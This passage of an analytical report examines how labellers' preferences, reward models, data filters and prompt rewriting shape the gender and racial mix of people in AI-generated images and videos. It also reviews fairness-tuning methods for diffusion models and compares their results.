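Suppose the starting network scores men 0.30 higher than women on the reward scale, and labellers choose the man in 55% of equal pairs, which implies a gap of 0.20. If training moves the reward model halfway towards the labellers' gap, it ends up at 0.25. A before-and-after comparison would show that preference training had reduced the bias, even though the labellers favoured men. If the labellers' gap were also 0.30, training would change nothing, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that the labellers had no bias.

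A cleaner test would train two reward models from the same network on the same pairs. One would use labellers' real choices, and the other would use a coin toss instead whenever a pair showed a man and a woman in the same job. If the first model scored male CEOs higher than the second did, labellers' choices in those pairs would be the cause. The pairs would need to be balanced for image quality, because otherwise labellers might choose men because the pictures of them were better.

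## Comparing generators before and after training on human judgements

Researchers can test what a generator picks up from a reward model by giving it the same neutral prompts before and after preference tuning. Cai and colleagues made the fullest such comparison, tracing gender and racial bias from labellers' choices through reward models to a tuned generator. Their generator makes videos rather than still images, and the prompts describe 42 everyday activities, such as baking, reading and working, without naming a job.

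### What the labellers chose

The researchers searched HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic for comparisons between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman doing one of these activities. HPDv2 had usable pairs for 26 activities, and its labellers chose the man more often in 18 of them. Pick-a-Pic had usable pairs for 18 activities, and its users chose the woman more often in 11.

The two groups of labellers seem to lean in opposite directions, but the evidence for either lean is weak. If a coin toss decided each activity, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. Counting activities also gives a narrow majority the same weight as a large one, and an activity with few pairs the same weight as one with many.

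The pictures in these pairs weren't matched, either. In HPDv2 they often came from different generators, so labellers may have preferred the picture of the man because a better generator made it. Some captions may also have specified a gender, and a labeller who rejects a picture of a woman because the caption specified a man isn't showing bias. Cai and colleagues don't say that they excluded such captions.

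### What the reward models learned

To test the reward models, the researchers did use comparable pictures. The image generator FLUX made 100 pictures for every combination of activity, gender and seven ethnic groups, or 58,800 pictures of men and women. Each reward model scored the pictures against a prompt that included the ethnicity and activity but used the word "person" in place of the gender. The researchers then subtracted the women's average score from the men's and expressed the difference in standard deviations. Three people checked a sample of 100 pictures, and for 97 of the pictures, at least two of the three agreed that it showed the kind of person requested.

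CLIP, the starting network for all three reward models in the test, scored men 0.07 lower than women. HPSv2.0, which is CLIP after further training on HPDv2, scored men 0.60 higher than women, and scored men higher in all seven ethnic groups. Since CLIP didn't favour men, HPSv2.0's preference for them must have come from training on HPDv2. Labellers' taste may not fully explain this preference, since the pictures in HPDv2 weren't matched.

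PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, scored men 0.12 lower than women, and HPSv2.1 scored them 0.10 lower. Both gaps match the direction of the slight lean towards women among Pick-a-Pic's users, but neither differs reliably from CLIP's (p = 0.41 for PickScore and 0.62 for HPSv2.1). HPSv2.1's developers never released its preference data, so outsiders can't check what its labellers chose.

### What tuning did to the videos

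The researchers then tuned a fast version of the video generator VideoCrafter-2 with each reward model in turn. Over 200 training steps, they adjusted the network so that its frames scored higher, while continuing ordinary training on real videos. Each tuned version made 2,940 videos from prompts that did not specify gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies".

The published gender scores, (men − women) / total, were 0.80 before tuning and 0.91, 0.37 and 0.23 afterwards. The table converts them to percentages.

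| Reward model used for tuning | Preference data | Reward model's score gap (men − women) | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | HPDv2 | +0.60 | 96% |
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic | −0.12 | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | Unreleased | −0.10 | 61% |

All three changes are too large to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for each). Faces whose apparent gender shifts between frames can't explain them either, because before tuning, 98% of frames had the same gender label as the video overall.

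On average, the videos shifted towards each reward model's preference. Two of the three reward models made the output less male, so learning from people's choices doesn't always make a generator show more men.

The sizes of the changes don't fit nearly as well. HPSv2.0 had by far the largest gap between men and women, yet it changed the videos least. This is partly because a generator that already produces 90% men has little room to produce more, but the mismatch remains when the changes are expressed as odds. Tuning with HPSv2.0 multiplied the odds of a man by 2.4, while tuning with PickScore divided them by 4.2 and tuning with HPSv2.1 divided them by 5.8.

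PickScore's results look even stranger when broken down by ethnic group. It scored Indian men 0.15 higher than Indian women, but tuning with it cut the share of men among Indian people from 93% to 63%. Its scores favoured women most among Latino people, but tuning reduced the share of men least in that group, to 86%.

The released video generator T2V-Turbo-V1 is a version of VideoCrafter-2 that its developers tuned with HPSv2.1 and two models that score videos. Cai and colleagues found that it drew more men than the original, 92% compared with 88%, although tuning with HPSv2.1 alone had sharply reduced the share of men in their own version. The video-scoring models or the rest of the training must have outweighed HPSv2.1's effect. InstructVideo, another released generator, which its developers tuned with HPSv2.0, drew 76% men, compared with 74% for its base model, a difference that could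 be chance.

The base generator's male skew apparently didn't come from its training videos. Among the clips of these activities for which the researchers could identify a gender, about 45% showed men. They suspect the skew came from the earlier image generator on which VideoCrafter-2 was built.

The training videos lean slightly towards women, and ordinary training on them continued during tuning, so they might have pushed the generator towards women regardless of the reward. The paper reports no run with the reward switched off, which would have tested this. But the run with HPSv2.0 used the same videos and ended with more men, so the videos can't explain the difference between reward models.

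### Reversing the labels

Real labellers' choices leave too much uncertain, so the researchers assigned the choices themselves. They paired every FLUX picture of a man with every picture of a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same activity, which gave 2.94 million pairs. They then made two datasets from these pairs, marking the man as the preferred image throughout one and the woman throughout the other. Both datasets also included 537,660 HPDv2 pairs without faces.

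The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from CLIP, and used each model to tune the video generator. One reward model scored men 1.53 standard deviations higher than women, and the other scored them 0.74 lower. After tuning with the first, the published gender score for the videos was 0.96, which corresponds to 98% men. After tuning with the second, it was 0.31, or 65% men.

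This is the clearest evidence that labels alone can change whom a generator shows. The pictures, the starting network and the tuning procedure were the same, so the 33-point difference in the share of men must come from the labels. Labels favouring men raised that share by 8 points and labels favouring women lowered it by 25, but the two effects were about equally strong when measured in odds, since each changed the odds of showing a man by a factor of about 5.

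No real group of labellers chooses the same gender every time. Cai and colleagues didn't test a milder preference, such as the man winning 55% of pairs, so their experiment can't show how much skew a slight bias would add. Training was also short, and a generator tuned on labels that always favoured women still drew mostly men. Longer tuning would presumably have moved it further.

The test prompts used the same activities as the reward models' training. Relative to the reward model's own preference, the videos of people sleeping, stretching and reading shifted most in both directions. An average over 42 activities may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen with "a CEO".

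The made-up labels also make the result for HPSv2.1 harder to explain. That reward model's average gap was only 0.10, but training on it produced videos with fewer men than training on a reward model built to prefer women, whose average gap was 0.74. A direct preference for women over men can't account for that, so HPSv2.1 must reward something else that tends to appear with women.

Attractiveness is a plausible explanation. Mannering and colleagues found that HPSv2.1 and PickScore both reward attractive faces, and that tuning with either one makes faces younger and more feminine. FLUX's men and women may be about equally attractive, in which case a comparison of its pictures would show almost no gender gap. But during tuning the generator can change anything that raises the score, and making a plain face prettier may turn a man into a woman. Nobody tested this on the videos. If this explanation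 is right, a reward model can pass a test on matched images and still change a generator's gender balance.

### Race doesn't follow the labels

White people made up 43% of the people in the preferred images from HPDv2 and 40% of those from Pick-a-Pic. Cai and colleagues read this as a strong preference for White people, but it may only reflect how common such pictures were. If White people also made up 43% of the people in HPDv2's rejected images, its labellers had no preference for them. The paper doesn't give the share among rejected images, so we can't tell from these figures whether labellers preferred White people.

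The reward models didn't learn a preference for White people from these data. CLIP scored them slightly higher. After training on HPDv2, HPSv2.0 gave them the lowest scores of any group and Middle Eastern people the highest. PickScore also scored White people slightly higher, but by no more than CLIP did.

The researchers tested the effect of tuning with prompts that said only "a person", using ten videos for each activity. The table shows the published deviations converted into counts, because the baseline for the deviations changes with the number of groups that appear.

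| Version | White | Middle Eastern | Black | East Asian | Latino | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 374 | 34 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 420 |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 364 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 420 |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 390 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 420 |
| Tuned with PickScore | 371 | 36 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 420 |

The White share was 89% before tuning and 87%, 93% and 88% afterwards. None of these changes is clearly larger than chance could explain. But the published White deviation fell from 0.64 to 0.37 with HPSv2.0, mostly because two groups had disappeared, which raised the baseline from a quarter to a half.

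The disappearance of Black and East Asian people is the more worrying result. They appeared in 12 of the 420 videos before tuning and in none after tuning with either version of HPS. Twelve videos are few, and they may come from only one or two activities, but a score based on deviations from the baseline can make their loss look like an improvement. For example, the paper's text reports better balance for Black people with HPSv2.1.

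According to the text, HPSv2.1 also greatly reduced the representation of Latino people (−0.4352). In the paper's table, however, that number is the change in their gender score, meaning that more of them were women. No Latino people appeared in response to "a person" before or after this tuning.

One change does fit the reward models' preferences. HPSv2.0 favoured Middle Eastern people, and their number rose from 34 to 56. HPSv2.1 favoured Latino people, but none appeared. Tuning has very little to reinforce when a generator almost never draws a group. Classifiers also struggle to distinguish White from Middle Eastern people, so some of the increase in Middle Eastern people may come from darker hair or warmer light.

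### OpenAI's filter and its reversal

OpenAI tested the effect of DALL·E 2's safety filter using a prompt for a CEO. Most of the people shown were men without the filter, and almost all were men with it, though the labels used to build the filter did not record which images people liked.

OpenAI used people's judgements to train the filter in two ways. It first set an early version to flag nearly anything that might be violent or sexual, and had people label what it flagged. Most of those images were harmless, so training on the labels reduced the filter's false alarms. OpenAI also looked for images similar to bad ones that the filter tended to miss, and had people label those too. If labellers were more likely to label a picture sexual when it showed a woman, the filter would have learned to do the same, but OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of the labels by gender.

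The filter's effect on the captions seems too small to explain the change in the images of CEOs. It made "woman" 14% rarer and "man" 6% rarer, which reduces the ratio of women to men by about 9%. If 70% of the CEOs in the data had been men, that reduction would have raised their share to only about 72%. Either the filter removed a far larger share of the pictures of female executives than of women in general, or the generator exaggerated the difference. OpenAI gave no counts, so the test may also have used only a few images.

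OpenAI then tried to undo the damage, without putting the violent and sexual images back, by giving more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filter had thinned out. In OpenAI's example, a dataset starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. That leaves twice as many cats as dogs, so counting every remaining dog twice restores the balance.

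Real images don't come in such neat groups, so OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each image $x$ that had survived the filter then got the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an 80% chance that an image came from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier simple, because a very accurate one might have learned the filter's exact rule. The aim was to recognise broad kinds of picture that the filter had made rarer, and the classifier could do this for pictures of women without anyone specifying women as a category.

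With the weights applied, the loss of "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and "man" went from a 6% loss to a 1% gain. OpenAI's post swaps the two words when reporting these figures, but The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* matches them correctly. When OpenAI trained the filtered generator further with these weights, its output on the biased examples came much closer to the unfiltered copy's.

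Filtering the data added a skew towards men, and correcting for the filter largely removed it, which is good evidence that the filter caused it. The correction did not reduce the male majority that existed before filtering. It also did not show why the filter had removed more images of women, and OpenAI's later account of DALL·E 3 still offered both earlier explanations, sexualised images and a biased filter.

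### Still images of faces

Two comparisons on still images come closer to ordinary preference tuning, but neither used job prompts. In one, Mannering and colleagues tuned a small face generator with PickScore, which made its faces younger, more feminine and more often White. The generator takes no text, so no prompt specified whom to show. The researchers made 1,000 faces before tuning and another 1,000 afterwards from the same random noise, so they could see how each face changed.

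Using the same starting noise before and after training makes the comparison more sensitive, because the two sets of faces don't differ through chance variation in the noise. The team's other tuned generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, is a weaker test of gender because at least some of its prompts described the person as "he" or "she", which limited how far the gender balance could move.

Training shifted the face generator towards White people, but the share of White people in the videos stayed flat. This may be because 89% of the people in the videos were already White before training, which left little room for an increase.

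The other comparison used FLUX.1-dev, a much stronger generator. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* scored how similar its faces were to one another before and after tuning with HPSv2.1, using 800 prompts that asked for a variety of people.

| Training method | Face similarity, HPSv2.1 only | Face similarity, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | HPSv2.1 score, HPSv2.1 only |
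|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.280 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.252 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.276 | 0.367 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.306 | 0.296 |

With HPSv2.1 as the only reward, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO made the faces more alike, and some prompts for different people produced nearly identical faces. SRPO didn't have this effect, but it also didn't raise the HPSv2.1 score, so it may have avoided the problem because it barely optimized for the reward. With CLIP added as a second reward, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO produced slightly more varied faces than the untuned generator, while SRPO produced less varied ones.

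The same generator, trained on the same labellers' choices, can therefore produce quite different results depending on how a developer trains it and what else the training rewards. These scores don't directly measure gender or race, though. A generator could start giving every man the same face without changing the share of men it draws.

### Which stage of training changed the output

A comparison can also mislead if it covers several stages of training at once. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) illustrates the problem in language models. It compares models after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, then after preference tuning, and then after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check. One of its measures is how varied in meaning the profiles of women and men are.

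When the gender was given, supervised fine-tuning reduced the variety of women's profiles by 0.73 standard deviations relative to men's. The difference was 0.67 after preference tuning and 0.72 after the last stage, so nearly all of it had appeared before the models learned from anyone's preferences. When the gender was assumed instead, supervised fine-tuning increased the variety of women's profiles by 0.38 standard deviations relative to men's, but the difference was close to zero after preference tuning.

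These measures concern the variety of texts, so they don't predict who will appear in pictures of CEOs. But image generators go through similar training stages. Qwen-Image-2.0's developers ended its ordinary training with images picked partly by hand for how the images looked, then began preference tuning. Comparing its earliest version with the finished product would mix the effects of both stages. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, the "before" pictures have to come from the last version that preceded it.

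## Reducing bias in the labels, the reward model and the training

Before they release a generator, developers can change how labellers make their choices, how a reward model turns those choices into scores, or how the generator learns from the scores. The evidence is strongest for changing how the generator learns, because several teams have retrained generators to show a more even mix of people and counted who appeared in images of jobs. Nobody appears to have changed how labellers work and then checked whom the resulting generator shows as a CEO.

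### Collecting labels differently

A common proposal is to recruit a wider range of labellers. In the DIVE dataset, 20 to 30 people from different groups rated each image. But Rastogi and colleagues used DIVE to compare groups and to test whether language models could stand in for them, not to tune an image generator.

A varied pool of labellers can't help if the options are all alike. A labeller who sees four male CEOs, for example, can't choose a woman. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents more than 233,000 comparisons of chatbot answers by 3,603 paid people in the United States, Italy, France, Brazil and India. Similarly, training on people's choices failed to steer a model towards a given value when the candidate answers came from ordinary random sampling, but it worked when the researchers deliberately generated answers that differed from one another.

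A wider pool of labellers also changes little if its members judge alike, as men and women did when Kay and colleagues had them pick photos for jobs. Suppose that female labellers chose the male CEO 53% of the time and a mixed team did so 55% of the time. With the weak penalty from the earlier example (β = 0.1), hiring only women would lower the share of men in the tuned model's CEO images from 95% to 89%.

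Asking labellers about image quality instead of taste may slightly reduce their bias towards attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues found that raters favoured these faces less when they judged fidelity than when they judged aesthetics. On the simulated leaderboard, the more attractive faces led by 117 points instead of 131, equivalent to winning about 66% of contests instead of 68%. The researchers propose testing other wordings, time limits and separate ratings for separate qualities. ImageReward's labellers already described each image and rated its quality before ranking, which may help explain why ImageReward responded less to attractiveness than the other preference models did. But it still favoured White people in the tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues, so this procedure does not prevent every bias.

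Other proposals would keep labellers' disagreements in the data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on language models, treats disagreement as information about people's values. It warns that when labels are pooled, a model gets the same reward for a decisive answer whether labellers agreed or were split. Recording the split would avoid the extra skew that majority votes create, but it would not remove a preference for male CEOs that most labellers shared.

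*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes replacing the single reward model with a set of them, weighted to match how the labellers' preferences were split. If 55% of labellers preferred the image of a man, 55% of the reward models would score it higher. A developer could tune one generator with each reward model and pick a generator at random for every request. With a weak enough penalty, about 55% of the CEOs would be men. This would require training and running several generators, and the proposal was developed for text.

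Developers could also give labellers balanced pairs, in which a man and a woman appear in equally good pictures. This would keep differences in image quality from being mistaken for a gender preference, but the labels would still record any real preference for men. To remove that preference, developers could add a mirrored copy of each choice, with the genders swapped and the other picture marked as the winner. The reversed-label experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests that such labels could change a generator's output, but the experiment used invented choices, and no one seems to have tried mirroring real ones.

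### Correcting the reward model's scores

Correcting an existing reward model is cheaper than collecting new labels. Mannering and colleagues wanted scores to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. They adjust each score $S$ using $A$, a separate model's estimate of how attractive the face is:

$$\hat{S} = S + aA + b$$

They choose the numbers $a$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert S - \hat{S} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat{S})$$

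The first term is the squared change in the scores, which keeps the correction small. The second contains the mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing a face's attractiveness helps to predict its corrected score, and is zero when the two are independent. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms. In effect, the correction subtracts the part of the score that attractiveness predicts.

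The researchers fitted this correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000 from each. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The correlation was no higher than 0.11 for any of the 20 combinations of four reward models and five generators. The correction can also leave most of the score unchanged, because a correlation of 0.33 means attractiveness accounts for only about 11% of the variation in scores.

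However, Mannering and colleagues didn't use the corrected scores to tune a generator. Tuning would change the generator's images, so a correction fitted beforehand might stop working. The generator could also learn to exploit the attractiveness model's mistakes.

For CEOs, this correction could backfire by producing more images of men. If tuning with HPSv2.1 and PickScore shifted images towards women because of a preference for attractive faces, removing that preference would undo the shift but leave any association between "CEO" and men in place. To remove that association, a developer would also have to correct for gender, separately for each job.

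### A neutral reward or a counter-bias

Even a perfect correction for gender would only make the reward neutral, so a generator that draws 70% male CEOs would stay at 70%. Moving it to parity takes a counter-bias, such as a bonus for every picture of a woman. The bonus needed to move the odds of drawing a man from $o$ to a target $t$ is

$$\beta \ln(o/t)$$

With β = 0.1 and a target of 50%, the bonus for this generator is 0.085, much less than the 0.20 gap that a 55% preference creates. A target of 69% men, to match the US workforce, would need a bonus of only 0.005.

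But a fixed bonus suits only one starting mix. The same 0.085 would lower a job that starts at 95% men only to 89%, and would push a balanced job down to 30% men. It would worsen the existing skew for nurses. The bonus also hits its target only if training reaches the optimum. If training covered only a third of the distance, as it did in the text experiment by Ferrara and colleagues, the CEOs would end at 64% men. A reward calculated across several images together can avoid this problem by shrinking as the mix approaches the target.

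### Rewarding a batch of images

A reward for gender balance has to score a batch of images made from the same prompt, because a single picture of a male CEO doesn't show what share of the model's CEOs are women.

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) extends preference tuning from comparing single outputs to comparing groups of outputs. The paper applies this method to gender and race in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images of jobs, using groups of six. Comparing groups would also let labellers ask for a particular mix of male and female CEOs, as Richter and colleagues' survey respondents did.

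Most methods skip the labellers and use a classifier to count who appears. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023), Shen, Du and colleagues generated 24 or more images at a time and used a classifier to estimate each person's gender or race. They then computed the smallest set of changes that would bring the batch to the target shares. If 20 of 24 people looked like men and the target was an even split, the method would typically pick the eight or so who were easiest to change and train the generator to draw women from the same starting noise. Other terms in the training loss kept the rest of the picture similar and the faces realistic.

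Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, used a simpler reward. For each prompt, Stable Diffusion 2 made 16 images, and a classifier sorted the people into four skin tones. The reward was

$$-\sqrt{\sum_{a}\left(p_a - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2}$$

where $p_a$ is the share of images with skin tone $a$. It is 0 when each tone appears four times and about −0.87 when all 16 people have the same tone. Because this is one score for the whole batch, it gives the generator little information about which images helped.

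Newer methods give each image its own credit. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, introduce Fair-GRPO, which counts how many of the $N$ images fall into each category. For gender, an image in a category with $N_k$ members earns

$$\ln\frac{N - N_k}{N_k}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a batch of 14 men and two women, each woman earns 1.95 and each man loses 1.95. At eight of each, everyone gets zero. But if a batch contains no women at all, there is no image to reward.

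*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* describes MultiMaxPO, which handles that case better. It keeps the classifier's partial scores instead of forcing each face into a category, and takes the best score for each category within a set of $k$ images. A face that looks slightly more like a missing group than the others do can therefore still earn credit. If every image fell clearly into one category, the average score of a set would be

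$$\sum_d \left[1 - (1 - q_d)^k\right]$$

where $q_d$ is the chance of drawing category $d$. With $k = 1$ this always equals 1, whoever appears, which is the mathematical version of the point that one image can't be balanced. With $k = 2$, a generator that draws 85% men scores 1.26 and a balanced one scores 1.5.

### Results for jobs

The table compares the generators before and after training. The gender gap is the difference between men's and women's shares, averaged over jobs, and the race gap is the average difference between the shares of any two of four groups. The training prompts did not include the jobs used in these tests.

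| Method | Generator | Test prompts | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 50 jobs | Gender gap | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Shen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 50 jobs | Race gap | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2 | 100 jobs | Distance from equal skin-tone shares | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| MultiMaxPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 200 jobs | White share | 57% | 27% |
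| MultiMaxPO, trained on jobs | FLUX.1-dev | 200 jobs | Larger gender's share | 65% | 60% |

A gender gap of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16, and a gap of 0.16 to about 58 to 42. The drop from 0.67 to 0.16 is the largest change in gender in the table. The 50 jobs included senator, cardiologist and associate dean. The method also worked on less uniform prompts taken from LAION's captions, but much less well for race, where the gap fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

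Fair-GRPO isn't in the table because Chen and colleagues tested it on plain prompts and on descriptions such as "a professional person", not on jobs. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on their index of gender, age and race diversity from 0.52 to 0.68, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same classifiers supplied both the reward and the index, so some of the gain could come from training the model to produce images that the classifiers mislabel. The evidence for MultiMaxPO is stronger in this respect, because measurements with two classifiers not used in training also showed more racial balance.

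Totals across many jobs can hide imbalances within individual jobs. The untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was already close to balanced on gender across the 200 jobs, but the total could look the same if every CEO were a man and every nurse a woman. For race, MultiMaxPO brought the overall shares much closer to equal, yet only 19% of the batches of 16 images contained all five racial groups, up from 9%. If the generator picked each group at random with equal probability for every job, 86% of batches would contain all five. Many jobs must therefore still lean towards certain groups, and the published totals don't show which way the images of CEOs lean.

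The training prompts also matter. MultiMaxPO's developers first trained FLUX.1-dev on prompts for "a person", for which it drew 91% women, so training for balance pushed it towards men. On job prompts, where it already drew 65% men, MultiMaxPO left that share unchanged and a version of the counting method raised it to 71%. The improvement for FLUX.1-dev in the table came only after they trained it on jobs. Wording also affected the results. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the racial balance after training was worse for "a professional headshot", a common way to show a CEO, than for a portrait or a candid photo at work.

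### Image quality and cost

Training for balance can conflict with training on people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues tuned copies of the same generator with different rewards. They measured skin tones in images generated from job prompts and other descriptions of people, and ImageReward scores for images generated from general prompts.

| Reward used for tuning | ImageReward score | Distance from equal skin-tone shares |
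|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| ImageReward | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Correct objects in the picture | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Skin-tone balance | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The second row shows that tuning with ImageReward alone made skin tones less varied. Tuning with the reward for correct objects barely changed them, so further training in general doesn't seem to be the cause, although the runs also used different training prompts. ImageReward may have inherited the bias from the network it was built on, so the result doesn't establish that its labellers preferred any skin tone. In the combined run, the generator kept most of the gains in both ImageReward's score and skin-tone balance.

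The two 2026 methods reportedly caused little or no loss of image quality. With MultiMaxPO, the average PickScore on job prompts rose slightly, from 0.784 to 0.793, and Fair-GRPO left its quality scores almost unchanged. But these scores come from models that are themselves biased, and MultiMaxPO's developers acknowledge that human evaluation is still needed. Shen and colleagues found visible damage when they retrained the part of Stable Diffusion that draws the picture. Skin texture got worse, and the classifier labelled some faces as one gender when they looked like the other to people. Retraining only the text encoder mostly avoided these problems.

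The computing time needed for training has fallen to a level that most developers could manage. Shen and colleagues trained their model for about 48 hours on eight graphics processors, or 384 processor-hours. A MultiMaxPO run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took 19 to 23 processor-hours on newer hardware. Neither method adds computation when a user requests a picture.

### Who sets the target shares

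In all these trials the researchers chose the target, usually equal shares for each group. Shen and colleagues argue that equal shares won't suit every case and that users should be able to set their own target. For CEOs, the target would be 50% women for parity, 31% to match CEOs in the US workforce, and about 34% to match the average preference of the people Richter and colleagues surveyed. Fair-GRPO and MultiMaxPO also allow unequal targets, but their developers tested only equal ones.

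The target also depends on the choice of categories. Shen and colleagues put White, Middle Eastern and Latino people in one group, so equal shares would give the three combined 25% of the pictures. MultiMaxPO aims for 20% White and 20% Latino people and has no category for Middle Eastern people, so a generator could not meet both targets exactly.

Balancing one trait can worsen the bias in another. When Shen and colleagues balanced only race, the gender gap rose from 0.67 to 0.74. When they balanced gender and race together, the share of people who looked older fell from 20% to 15%, although age was not a target. They then added a target of 25% older people within each combination of gender and race, because otherwise the generator could have met it by drawing young White women and old Black men. The overall share reached 24.8%, with more variation between individual jobs. The same precaution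 would matter for CEOs, since a generator could reach 50% women while making all the women young.

Rare groups are harder to make more common, because these methods can only increase groups that the generator already draws at least occasionally. After MultiMaxPO training on ten combinations of race and gender, the rarest combination appeared in 24% of batches, up from 14%. None of the methods that target gender has a category for nonbinary people. When Shen and colleagues trained on several kinds of prompt at once, the generator drew more faces that blended male and female features. They reported this as a side effect, and their loss function pushes such faces towards one category or the other.

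## Prompt rewriting and other corrections after training

A company can also change who appears in a generator's images without retraining it. It can edit the user's prompt, adjust the image during generation, or check finished images and generate new ones if needed. These corrections don't remove whatever the generator learned from labellers or training images, so the skew returns whenever someone runs it without them.

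### Adding gender and race to the prompt

The simplest correction is a program that detects a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a CEO", and randomly adds "female" or "male" before the generator receives it. Generators usually depict the gender named in the prompt, as Stable Diffusion did in the test by Seshadri and colleagues.

Suppose that the program adds a gender to a fraction $f$ of prompts and picks "male" with probability $t$. If the generator always obeys, and draws a share $p$ of men when left alone, the final share of men is

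$$f\,t + (1-f)\,p$$

If $p$ = 95% and a fair coin decides which gender to add, adding a gender to half the prompts lowers the share to 72.5%, and adding one to every prompt lowers it to 50%. The correction also hides labellers' influence from auditors. If preference tuning had raised $p$ from 85% to 95%, auditors testing a product that adds a gender to half the prompts would see a rise of only five points.

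*Aligned but Stereotypical?* found that when a prompt specified one trait, the images became more skewed on the others. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. A program that adds only gender to prompts could therefore produce more female CEOs but make them look more alike.

OpenAI made a correction of this general kind to DALL·E 2 in July 2022. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a "system level" technique that applied when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. It aimed to reflect the diversity of the world's population, rather than equal racial shares or the US workforce. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not publish the starting figure, so the rise could have been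 from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also published no counts for particular jobs.

The announcement didn't explain how the technique worked. According to NBC News' *No quick fix*, users suspected that OpenAI was adding words such as "female" or "Black" to their prompts at random, but this was a rumour.

*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) cites an account by Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben of hidden instructions that Leben extracted from GPT-4 in December 2023. The instructions required the chatbot to specify gender and ancestry in its image descriptions, and to give different ancestries equal probability. The rule was gone a month later. Changes like this may be one reason tests of DALL·E 3 report such different shares of women.

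### Asking for diversity

Another approach is to ask for diversity in general terms, without specifying whom to show. Raza and colleagues repeated their test of five generators with explicit diversity instructions in the prompts, again making ten images per job. The table shows the shares without and with the instructions.

| Generator | Women among CEOs | White people among CEOs | Women among software engineers | Women among nurses |
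|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70% → 100% | 10% → 40% | 60% → 100% | 30% → 29% |
| Imagen 4.0 | 50% → 90% | 100% → 0% | 0% → 90% | 100% → 40% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% → 33% | 100% → 60% | 0% → 43% | 100% → 100% |
| SDXL Turbo | 0% → 60% | 100% → 0% | 0% → 30% | 100% → 100% |
| Grok-2 | 0% → 100% | 90% → 30% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Some of these changes are improvements. DALL·E 3's CEOs went from 80% Asian to 40% Asian, 40% white and 20% Black. Others replaced one uniform result with another. Grok-2's CEOs went from all men to all women, and SDXL Turbo's nurses from all white women to all Black women. FLUX's nurses barely changed. With so few images, chance could easily explain FLUX's apparent drop in female CEOs, but not a swing from 0% to 100%.

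Three of the five generators still drew every nurse as a woman. In those three, the instruction seems to have had the effect of "show fewer white men" rather than "show a mix".

ChatGPT did something similar in the informal test by Mind the Product. The writer repeated the 11 job prompts with an instruction to avoid stereotypes about gender, race, age and background. Going by the article's descriptions, 10 of the 11 people were now women. Nine had racially ambiguous features, and nine had similar short dark hair. The CEO, previously a white man in his mid-fifties, was one of these women.

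A system asked for one CEO free of stereotypes still has to show a particular person, and the least stereotypical choice may be the same woman every time. A program that chooses at random for each prompt avoids this repetition.

Hidden instructions can also work against the person who wrote the prompt. Generators that use a language model to process prompts often have a system prompt, built-in instructions for interpreting what the user typed. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* compared several ways of changing these instructions or the user's prompt. The scores below are for neutral job prompts and combine gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. They run from 0 (even shares) to 1 (everyone in one group).

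| Correction | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| System prompt removed | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| User's prompt rewritten | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

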